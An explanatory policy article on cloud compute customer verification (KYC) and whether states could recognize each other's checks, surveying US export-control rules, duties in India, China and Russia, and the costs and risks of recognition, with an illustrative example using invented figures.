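# Mutual recognition of cloud customer verification between jurisdictions

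## What is cloud customer verification, and what would it mean for states to recognize it?

Cloud customer verification means checking who is renting computing power. Compute providers, which include both large cloud companies and operators of single data centers, collect a customer's identity details and compare them with evidence, such as an entry in a company register. The practice comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer (KYC). According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), the international standard requires a bank to verify who its client is, identify the client's beneficial owners (the natural persons who ultimately own or control it) and understand the purpose of the business relationship.

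Some governments require, or have proposed requiring, compute providers to make similar checks. A customer that rents computing power in several countries can expect to answer much the same questions under each country's law. A state could reduce this repetition by accepting a check made under another state's rules. Here, the "verifying state" is the one whose rules and supervision governed the check, and the "accepting state" is the one that would treat the check as sufficient. How much the accepting state concedes depends on what the check contains and which part of it that state takes on trust.

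### How a provider verifies a customer

Cloud customer verification ties an account to a legal entity and to the people behind it. A login provides more limited identification, since it ties activity only to the account. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, separates "authenticated account identity" from "full regulatory KYC".

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim 2023) sets out the steps. The provider begins by collecting the customer's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It also collects the dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key personnel and beneficial owners. The customer says in general terms what the computing power is for. If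 the customer is a reseller, which buys capacity to rent it to others, the provider may also have to look into the reseller's customers.

Then the provider checks these details against evidence, chiefly government registries at home and abroad. This is difficult because customers can fake much of the information that providers routinely hold, such as names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper also notes that websites already offered AI-generated pictures of plausible identity cards, and that forged business documents could follow. It still judges identity verification likely to be feasible if the process is rigorous and focuses on the few customers who rent computing power on a very large scale. For those customers, a provider could commission intelligence reports on the owners, as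 banks do for risky clients.

Finding the beneficial owner means tracing shareholdings up through holding companies, and sometimes shell companies, to individual people. Definitions differ over where to stop. The US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A beneficial owner is always a person, whereas the ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain, and a provider can find one without recording the other. A large listed company may have no shareholder near 25 percent, but export rules can still depend on the country where it has its headquarters.

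Once it has the names, the provider screens them against official lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this step for companies that sell chips, and it would look much the same for companies that rent them out. The seller compares the customer with US sanctions and export-control lists, including the Entity List, which names organizations subject to special license requirements. It then signs a form attesting that it has done the screening, verified the beneficial owners and resolved any warning signs. Commercial software does much of the comparing, but if its company records are old or incomplete, it will miss an owner who has taken trouble to hide.

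In the last step, which has no end date, the provider watches for changes, such as a contract that grows beyond the stated project or a pattern of use that does not fit the stated purpose. Because providers bill by the hour for each chip, they can estimate a customer's total computation from its bill. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a regulatory threshold. They expect some customers to respond by splitting up their work, as bank customers split large transactions into small ones when US banks had to report those above $10,000. If a customer divides its work between providers, no single provider sees the total.

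### Why governments want it, and what providers can see

Egan and Heim proposed customer verification to address a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips through the cloud, and no US rule required the provider to identify the customer. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would make US companies lose market share and push China toward its own suppliers. Verification would allow more targeted restrictions, because a provider can cut off rented access at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. They also wanted the government to learn who was training the most capable AI models, so they proposed applying the full checks only above a threshold of computation. The threshold would initially be near the amount used to train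 GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of models in 2023.

Their work is the one later writers usually cite for the idea, but it credits Microsoft with an earlier proposal. They planned to build on an executive order of January 2021 that told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). By then, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the policy had three purposes: keeping foreign hackers off US servers, closing the gap in the chip controls, and overseeing the most advanced AI. These purposes call for different checks, so two states that both require customer verification may be looking for different people. A hacker may need only a small account,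 so a rule aimed at hackers has to cover almost every customer, while a rule aimed at large training runs can ignore nearly all of them.

According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers know very well how much computing power a customer uses, because they bill for it, and the customer can hardly falsify that record. Providers can often also tell what kind of work is running, such as the training of a large model, from power consumption and the traffic between machines. In one set of experiments, software trained on such data distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy, though Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Cloud services are normally designed so that the provider can't see the customer's code and data. The provider knows who the customer is only from information that the customer has supplied and the provider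 has managed to confirm.

This matters for recognition because usage records, the well-founded part of verification, can't be used to predict what a customer will do in another provider's data center. States could recognize each other's identity checks, but these are the part of verification where fraud is easiest and where quality varies most between providers.

### Four kinds of acceptance

People use "recognition" loosely for several arrangements that put different burdens on the states involved.

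Under **mutual recognition**, two or more states accept checks made under each other's rules, even if those rules differ. The bodies that accredit testing laboratories and certifiers have long worked this way. Through two international associations, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, they have agreed to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts a country's participation in either association's arrangement as one sign of its capacity for cross-border AI oversight.

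An **equivalence decision** is a one-sided finding by a state that foreign rules achieve the same result as its own, and the state can withdraw it later. European data protection law has a similar mechanism. Heim and colleagues recount that the European Commission twice accepted US arrangements, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, as adequate protection for Europeans' personal data, and that the EU's highest court overturned both. The United States had negotiated over each arrangement, but both ended without its consent.

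**Reliance** happens between companies. A bank may use another bank's identity check on a shared client, but it usually remains liable if the check is wrong. The regulator permits this without vouching for the check.

**Harmonization** makes the rules of different states the same. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering, which its members write into their own laws. Common rules make it easier for states to accept each other's checks, but two countries can have identical requirements and each still insist that its own companies do the checking.

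Most of the writing on compute providers argues for harmonization. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to persuade its partners to adopt an aligned scheme, and eventually to found a body for computing power like the Task Force. Heim and colleagues come closer to recognition when they briefly suggest that the United States could let providers meet its requirements by reporting to the government of the allied country where the customer is domiciled, perhaps on condition that the two governments exchange some information. Allison and Triolo sketch a similar system, in which AI developers report to their own governments and US cloud companies only confirm that they have done so. Both proposals mainly concern reports about what customers are doing, and they leave open whether a US provider could rely on a foreign provider's finding of who the customer is.

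### What exactly a state would accept

A state could accept any of three things, and it takes more on trust with each.

The smallest is an **identity finding** that one customer, a company, had a particular registration number, directors and owners on a certain date. The accepting state, or a provider under its rules, can ask for the file and examine the evidence. The finding covers only that customer and can become outdated. If the company changes hands a week later, the file is still accurate for the date of the finding but misleading about who owns the company now.

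A state could instead accept a provider's **verification procedure** and, with it, the results for every customer who passed through it, without reviewing each customer's file. Somebody would have to establish that the procedure works and that the provider follows it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement for US chip exporters. Accredited auditors would review whether a company had carried out its checks in line with official guidance, and would report in a standard, machine-readable form. They concede that the company itself has to flag the customers who cross the reporting threshold, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave them out. They would address this by comparing the reports with export licenses and shipping records that the US government already holds. An accepting state would usually have far fewer such records about a foreign provider.

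The broadest thing a state could recognize is another state's **rules and supervision**. It would then be accepting every provider under that state's authority, including companies that do not exist yet. The text of the law is a poor guide to whether this is wise, as American banking history shows. The Bank Secrecy Act required US banks to report large cash transactions, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. A foreign government that had studied only the statute in 1980 would have badly misjudged what American banks knew about their customers. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that compute providers would need spot checks, and perhaps licenses, if governments were to depend on their screening.

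### Who the customer is, and whether to serve it

All three differ from the **eligibility decision**, which is whether an identified customer may have the computing power. Who owns a company is a matter of fact, so two honest investigators ought to reach the same answer, but whether a provider may serve that company depends on a particular state's law and foreign policy. Japan and the United States could agree on every name in an ownership chain and still treat the customer differently.

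Existing proposals tend to combine checking facts about a customer with judging whether the customer is acceptable. Egan and Heim's requirements range from confirming an address to determining whether board members have "significant ties to a country of concern", and each government will decide for itself which countries those are. Screening involves both fact and judgment. Whether a name appears on a list is a factual question, but every state writes its own lists, so a customer cleared against Japanese lists may still appear on US ones. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because a government may refuse a customer based on intelligence that no provider has seen, and the same reason applies here.

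Separating identity findings from eligibility decisions makes recognition much easier to imagine. Few governments would let a foreign state decide who gets access to export-controlled technology, but accepting a foreign finding about who owns a company is a much smaller concession. The two are not completely separate, however, because what an investigator records depends on the decision the record is meant to support. If the verifying state's rules don't require the location of the ultimate parent company, the file may omit it. The accepting state would then have an accurate identity finding that lacks the information it needs to decide eligibility under its own rules.

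### A customer with four countries behind it

Suppose a company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in another country, has rented computing power from a provider in Japan. The Japanese provider verified the company by collecting and checking its documents, tracing its owners and screening the names. The company now wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips from a provider in the United States.

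Japan is the verifying state and the United States is the accepting state. Singapore is neither, although its company register supplies much of the evidence. The parent company's home country takes no part in the check, but the outcome may depend on which country it is. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that US chip controls apply to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, including China, even when the subsidiary operates elsewhere. A rule in force since November 2026 applies a similar test to the customers of large data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

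The order is large, but Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run at the reporting threshold in the US proposals of 2023 and 2024 would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips for 90 days, sixty times as many chips as this customer wants. A scheme designed only to find the biggest training runs might not cover the company, but one designed to enforce chip controls would need to identify its parent company.

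The US provider must do some of the work itself, whatever the Japanese file contains. Only the US provider can monitor how the customer uses the US chips, and only US law determines whether the customer may have them. But it may not need to repeat the identity check. It could accept the Japanese finding about this one company on its own, accept it because an auditor has approved the Japanese provider's procedure, or accept it because the US government trusts Japan's rules and the officials who enforce them. The third option is unavailable if the Japanese provider made the check for commercial reasons and no Japanese rule required it, because then there was no official supervision to trust. The policy question is whether US law should let the provider rely on any of these or require it to verify the company again from the beginning.

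## Which states require cloud providers to identify customers, and how well do the rules match?

China, Russia and India each require compute providers to identify nearly every customer. The United States proposed a similar requirement for foreign customers in 2024 but appears never to have completed it. Since November 2026, a US export-control rule has instead required data centers abroad to find out whether companies from China and certain other countries are behind their large customers. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore appear to have no general identification requirement, although they are among the most likely partners for a recognition agreement with the United States.

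This complicates the case of the Singapore-registered company that a Japanese provider has verified and that now wants 1,000 H200 chips from a US provider. Japan may have no rule for the United States to recognize, but US law may already require the Japanese provider to do part of the check.

### An American duty that remained a proposal

The US draft rule of January 2024 began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. The order was aimed at hackers and covered US sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented servers and storage on which customers run their own software. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, explained in the draft rule that foreign hackers used American servers for an attack and then quickly moved to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record their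 customers' identities, which made it harder for US investigators to obtain a name by legal order.

The department had asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments, which show what providers did when no law required them to check customers' identities. Providers had no common set of questions for new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a method of payment. If that is still usual, identity records collected for purely commercial reasons may contain little that a foreign state could use. Some commenters doubted that a legal duty would help much, since capable hackers would find ways around it.

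Under the draft, each US provider would run a customer identification program to collect and verify the details of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The department would set minimum standards but take account of each provider's size, complexity and risks, so two providers could follow the same rule with different checks. A foreign state that wanted to accept the results would have to study the providers' programs as well as the rule.

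The draft would also have required US providers to ensure that any foreign company reselling their services verified its own customers to a US standard. A Tokyo company reselling American cloud capacity would have had to apply American rules in Japan, whatever Japanese law required. This requirement came from a second order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also called for reports whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

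The draft's exemption procedure came closest to recognition. A US provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt the provider itself, a type of account or a foreign reseller from the identification program. The provider would have to describe in writing how it followed security best practices to deter abuse, and the Secretary would decide whether those practices were good enough. The United States was therefore willing in principle to accept an alternative to its own identity check if it served the same purpose. But exemptions depended on a company's security practices, so good supervision by a foreign government would not have qualified the companies it supervised.

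However, the Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for customers in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were using US cloud services for hacking, or reselling them to hackers. Commenters warned that such measures would drive foreign customers to non-American providers.

No final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks but did not affect the 2021 order. The United States therefore has no general customer-identification rule that it could ask another state to recognize.

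### Chips for China, if the buyer checks its users

Customer verification entered binding US law another way, as a condition for selling chips. Until January 2026, the United States presumed it would refuse licenses to export advanced AI chips to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, if the exporter certifies several facts.

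Several of these facts concern people who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain the buyer's description of its KYC procedures and pass it on to the US government. The procedures have to keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programs and organizations on the Entity List. The exporter must also supply a list of intended cloud customers located in, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on models trained on them to users not disclosed in the license application.

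This may be the clearest case so far of the United States depending on customer checks by companies under another state's authority, here China's. The rule gives no credit for Chinese law or supervision, so this isn't recognition. The American exporter vouches for what the Chinese buyer has told it. The bureau promises to confirm relevant parts of the certifications routinely, by any method it thinks appropriate, but it is hard to see how it would confirm a list of cloud customers in Shanghai without China's help.

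The same rule is far stricter about measuring the chips. An independent laboratory must confirm each shipment's technical performance by testing a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the sample there and have no financial stake in the sale. The bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another. The rule is thus more relaxed about foreign identity checks than about foreign laboratories, even though a chip's speed is much easier to measure again than a customer's ownership. This is presumably because an American laboratory can test a chip before it leaves, while only the buyer knows who its customers will be.

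A company in China can have its application for H200s reviewed case by case, but the rule kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese-headquartered company that wants the same chips in a third country, such as Singapore.

### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers

Neither the draft nor the January rule stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in third countries. The chip controls left this gap because of how the bureau interpreted the export regulations. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the bureau concluded in 2009 that the regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014.

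The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows the gap by regulating the movement of chips, without declaring cloud computing to be an export. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia). The bureau will decide applications case by case.

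Under the export regulations, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding questions about a suspicious customer. The rule also covers indirect access, including access by customers who rent through a reseller.

The duty continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data center starts serving such a customer on a large scale years after the chips arrived, the owner or operator must obtain a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The duty also applies to chips built into foreign-made equipment, because the allowance that US export law often makes for a small share of American content in a foreign product does not apply here.

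The control covers data centers "wherever located", but the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so chips bought and used inside the United States would seem to fall outside § 744.24. In the example, much depends on where the US provider keeps its H200s. If they are in Virginia, no general US rule requires the provider to identify the customer, so there is no identification duty for the Japanese file to satisfy. If the provider would serve the company from a site in, say, Malaysia, who owns the company becomes decisive.

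### How many chips the threshold allows

The license requirement applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. This is consistent with the January rule, which lists the H200 as an example of a chip below its ceiling of 21,000.

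Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by the H200's 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data center can provide 757 H200s without exceeding it. That is about 95 servers with the usual eight chips each. The company in the example wants 1,000 chips, or 15,832,000 TPP, which is about a third over the threshold. The limit is lower for faster chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

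TPP measures capacity at a given moment, whereas the 2024 draft rule concerned the total computation in one training run. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would reach the old reporting threshold in 90 days. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a customer with 758 H200s would need more than 19 years. The November rule therefore covers many companies that are far from training a leading model.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese-owned company rents 400 H200s at each of two linked sites, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs a license. If the sites are separate, each provides 6,332,800 TPP and the operator doesn't need a license for either. A customer could also stay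 under the limit by renting from unrelated providers.

It is less clear how to count computing power when one site serves several customers. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Under the first wording, two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 chips each might both stay below the threshold, while under the second their combined total would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping such customers' computing power separate from the rest, and expects the counting method to be a main subject of public comments. The bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

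The license requirement exempts one type of use, commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its visitors. To rely on this exemption, an operator presumably has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is.

### Looking for the parent company

The headquarters test is older than the November rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces it to November 2023, when it applied to companies receiving chips. In 2025, the bureau announced that it would scrap the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the test to a different part of the regulations. The bureau confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that the test was still in effect. Exporters therefore have to identify a customer's parent and its headquarters before shipment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement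 pause has limits*.

The November rule requires data centers, as well as chip exporters and foreign chip factories, to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. This is broader than the test for a license. A Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake does not make a Singapore company Chinese-headquartered, but a provider that missed the investor would have trouble showing that its due diligence was robust. The bureau's summary gives no minimum percentage, whereas the common threshold for a beneficial owner is 25 percent.

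Even the two American rules of 2026 would require somewhat different customer records. The January rule covers remote users connected with eight named places, whereas the November rule covers those connected with Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, which also includes countries such as Myanmar. A provider that had recorded only whether each user was connected with a place on the January list would have to check its users again for the November rule. If it had recorded each user's parent company and where that parent is headquartered, it could apply both rules and any later version of the list.

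Data centers that were already serving such customers on a large scale before publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That leaves little time to trace the owners of existing customers, some of whom may have rented through intermediaries.

### What the rule offers foreign governments

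In its summary of the November rule, the bureau describes due diligence by companies, licenses and reporting, but does not mention accepting a foreign government's checks. That would be a considerable concession, which the bureau would probably have announced there. It presents foreign governments mainly as possible offenders. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. It may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

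The 2024 draft contained the same asymmetry. A country can lose access to American technology if its supervision is weak, but it has no defined way to show that its supervision is good and receive something in return. A government might still introduce customer verification to avoid the penalties, which could produce the kind of foreign rules that recognition needs. However, the summary does not describe what a government would have to do to be safe.

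The United States currently decides which companies in Southeast Asia to trust with advanced chips by their nationality. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if they file regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American company in Singapore can thus receive chips without a license, while a Japanese company there needs one, however well Japan or Singapore supervises it.

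Any partner that wanted better terms would also have to work out whom to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rule, but in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau may therefore not be free to decide how much weight to give foreign checks.

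### General duties in India, China and Russia

Outside the United States, the broadest duties to identify customers are in cybersecurity, anti-fraud and internet laws. These laws change often, so anyone drafting an agreement would need the current texts, but their main features are clear enough to compare.

India's rules are the closest to the American draft of 2024. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions covering data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers and networks. These providers must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates and purpose of the rental, the IP addresses the customer received and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions do not define "validated" or specify how far up a chain of companies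 the ownership pattern must go, so one provider might record an ultimate parent in a third country while another records only the immediate shareholders.

China's real-name rules apply across much of the internet. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires providers of cloud services and server hosting, among others, to obtain a user's real identity before supplying the service. The law contains no equivalent of the American search for a foreign parent company and has little need for one, because it is meant to let the Chinese authorities trace users.

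Russia has regulated hosting providers since 2023, under amendments to its main law on information. The law defines them as companies that provide computing power for placing information in systems permanently connected to the internet, which is broad enough to include much of the cloud industry. Providers must notify the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, which keeps a register of them. They may serve only customers who have identified themselves by an approved method. One such method is the state's digital identity service, which can be strong evidence of a Russian resident's identity, but few foreign customers could use it.

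Vietnam brought data centers and cloud services under its telecommunications law in 2023 and issued a detailed decree in December 2024. Vietnam is not in the table below because the extent of its duties to identify business customers is less clear.

### Likely partners without a general duty

The EU's closest equivalents to a customer identification rule for cloud providers are in neighboring fields. Its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires companies that register domain names to collect registrants' details and have procedures for verifying them. The directive also covers cloud companies, but mainly regulates the security of their systems. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell through them. Neither law creates a general duty for cloud providers to identify their customers, and the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore do not appear to have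 one either.

Providers in all these places still have some reason to check their customers' identities, because sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and companies. But the ban does not specify what evidence they must collect from everyone else. A provider could comply and still have records that would be of little use in tracing a customer's parent company.

### What already matches

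The table compares the US draft, the US rule now in force for data centers abroad and the three general duties.

| | US draft (2024) | US rule (November 2026) | India | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Trace foreign hackers; learn of large training runs | Stop companies from embargoed countries renting chips they could not buy | Investigate cyber incidents | Prevent fraud; make users traceable | State oversight of hosting |
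| **Providers covered** | US IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Data centers abroad with advanced chips under US export law | Data centers, cloud, virtual servers and private networks | Cloud and hosting, among many internet services | Hosting providers, broadly defined |
| **Who is identified** | Foreign customers | Large customers with a parent or headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country | All customers | All users | All customers |
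| **Evidence** | Each provider's own program, above a minimum standard | "Robust due diligence" | "Validated" details, method open | Real identity information | Approved methods, including state digital identity |
| **Ownership** | Beneficial owners | Ultimate parent, and any ownership or control from those countries | "Ownership pattern", depth undefined | No general duty to trace owners | No evident duty to trace owners |
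| **Threshold** | None for identity; a separate one for training reports | More than 12,000,000 TPP | None | None | None |
| **Records** | Secure storage of identity records | Five years, under general export rules | At least five years after the customer leaves | No period in the identity provision | Unclear |
| **Supervisor** | Commerce Department | Bureau of Industry and Security | CERT-In | Telecom, internet and police authorities | Roskomnadzor |

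The rules agree most on basic facts: a provider that follows any of them should learn its direct customer's name and, in most cases, an address or some other means of contact. The Indian and US rules also overlap on ownership and on keeping records for about five years, although the period starts when the customer leaves in India and normally runs from the export transaction in the United States. Several of these states could probably accept each other's identity findings with little change to the law if the findings covered only the customer's legal name, registration and address.

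Ownership is the most serious mismatch, because the November rule depends on knowing a customer's ultimate parent. A Chinese or Russian file can be correct and still omit the parent. An Indian file may include it, depending on how the provider reads two undefined words. Differences in threshold matter less than they seem to, since a state that checks every customer has also checked the large ones that the United States cares about. But India could not use the November rule to identify a hacker who rents one small server.

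The agencies that supervise providers differ as much as the customer files. India's CERT-In handles cyber incidents and Russia's Roskomnadzor oversees communications, so neither has the same reason as the US Bureau of Industry and Security to test whether a provider has found a customer's concealed Chinese parent company. A state that relied on their supervision when accepting foreign verification would depend on officials who rarely need to know this for their own work.

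With Japan the difficulty is almost the opposite. Under the American rule, a Japanese data center that rents out H200s on a large scale has to check its customers for Chinese ownership, wherever they are registered. Its files ought to identify each customer's parent company in a form that suits the American test. If the Japanese provider in the example did this work, the US provider would be asking for a check that US law already required. But no Japanese authority has a duty to inspect that check, and American officials can't simply go to a data center in Osaka and inspect it themselves.

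## What would states gain and risk by accepting each other's checks?

If the US provider accepts the Japanese file on the Singapore-registered company, the provider and the customer avoid a second check. If the file is wrong, the United States bears most of the harm because its export controls fail, while the Japanese provider and any officials who supervise it lose little. Recognition therefore means that one state does the checking and another suffers when a check fails. Governments have had the same problem with product safety and finance, and legal scholars have used that experience to work out when recognition is worth the risk.

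### What recognition would save

The most obvious gain is fewer repeated checks. If three countries each require verification, a customer that rents cloud services in all three submits three sets of company documents, and three providers trace the same owners through the same registers. A second investigator may catch what the first one missed, but most customers are presumably honest, so repeating their checks would uncover nothing.

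Recognition can also free officials for more important work. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration lacked the resources to do all its own testing, especially abroad. Its officials said that not having to test products in Europe would let them pay more attention to others, such as surgical gloves made in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security could similarly spend less time on customers that a competent partner had examined and more on resellers it knows little about.

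Fewer checks should also mean fewer copies of directors' and owners' personal data for thieves to steal. If the US provider could rely on a short statement of who the company is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, the directors' details could stay in Japan. This gain shrinks if the accepting state wants to see the evidence, and financial regulators have wanted to see a great deal. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) describes a 2008 arrangement in which the US and Australian securities regulators promised each other confidential financial data, examination reports and trading records on request.

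Small providers might gain most, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of verification software and trained staff. But small companies do not always welcome recognition. When the US securities regulator proposed it, American exchanges and brokers with mainly domestic business objected that foreign rivals would enter their market under lighter rules. A small American compute provider might make the same complaint about a Japanese one.

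The prospect of recognition may give other states a reason to adopt rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a "contagion effect" in which, once two states recognize each other, companies in a third are at a disadvantage and press their government to seek the same terms. Negotiations can also lead to better supervision. Before the United States and the EU agreed in 1997 to accept some of each other's product tests, European officials doubted that the US government could vouch for American testing bodies, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a program to oversee them. Recognition might similarly give Japan a reason to create a general identification duty for cloud providers.

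### Who bears the cost of a bad check

Verdier compares recognition to a prisoner's dilemma. Each state benefits if the others regulate strictly, but strict regulation is expensive, so each is tempted to rely on the others' efforts and spend less on its own. A country that wanted to attract data centers could let its providers do cursory checks. Quick registration would bring in customers, and many of the hackers and evaders of chip export controls among them would harm other countries.

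Such a country would not have to change its law, because foreign governments can't easily tell whether the officials who enforce it are competent, independent and concerned about harm to foreigners. In the 1990s, according to Verdier, it was common knowledge that Japanese banks were badly short of capital and met international standards only because their regulators were lenient. The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that had set the standards, had no formal means of monitoring or punishing this. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, a parliamentary investigation found that their supervisor had not been equipped to monitor them. Foreign governments often learn of such weaknesses only after the losses.

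Mutual recognition can also lead stricter states to loosen their own checks. Some American exchanges argued that the United States should relax its most burdensome rules before it let in foreign competitors. A US cloud provider would have a similar grievance if it took a week to trace a customer's owners and a foreign rival took an hour.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that providers in state A miss 2 percent of false identities, those in state B miss 5 percent and those in state C miss 20 percent. All figures in this example are invented. Without recognition, someone with a false identity who wants to rent chips in A must pass A's check and has a 2 percent chance of doing so. If all three states recognize each other's checks, that person can get verified in C and use the result in A. The chance of success rises to 20 percent, even though A's own checks are as careful as before.

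State A could check customers from C again. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, the share of false identities that pass both is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent. But the checks may share a weakness, such as reliance on the same inaccurate company register. In the worst case, every false identity that would pass A's check also passes C's, so 2 percent still get through and C's check adds nothing. The true figure is probably between 0.4 and 2 percent, but A would have trouble measuring it.

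Suppose 10,000 customers each want to rent in all three states and a check costs $200. Checking everyone three times costs 10,000 × 3 × $200 = $6 million, while checking everyone once costs $2 million, a saving of $4 million. To weigh that saving against the added risk, suppose also that ten of the customers are evaders with false identities, and that each gets one attempt per required check and uses the weakest check that a state accepts.

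| | No recognition | A and B recognize each other | All three recognize each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks per customer** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| **Evaders expected to enter A** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Evaders expected to enter B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Evaders expected to enter C** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total entries** | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Recognition among all three states saves $4 million and leads to 3.3 more entries, so it is worthwhile only if the average entry does less than about $1.2 million of harm. If only A and B recognize each other, they save $2 million and allow 0.3 more entries, which is worthwhile if the average entry does less than about $6.7 million of harm. Leaving out C preserves half the saving and avoids about 90 percent of the additional entries. This is a strong argument for starting with a few careful states, provided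 they can tell which state is C. C has good reason to favor the wider agreement, because its customers save money while A and B receive all the additional evaders.

The table understates the risk of evasion because an evader who fails in one state can try another. If the checks' errors are independent, an evader who tries all three will pass at least one with a probability of 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80), or about 25.5 percent. The states could reduce this risk by telling each other whom they have refused.

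The example also leaves out the cost of recognition. In US securities law, "substituted compliance" lets foreign firms satisfy some American requirements by following comparable rules at home. Gibson Dunn's *SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025) warns these firms that they may in effect answer to regulators in both countries and should be ready to document their compliance. A compute provider with similar obligations would save less than $200 on each check it avoided, because it would have to pay for this extra compliance work.

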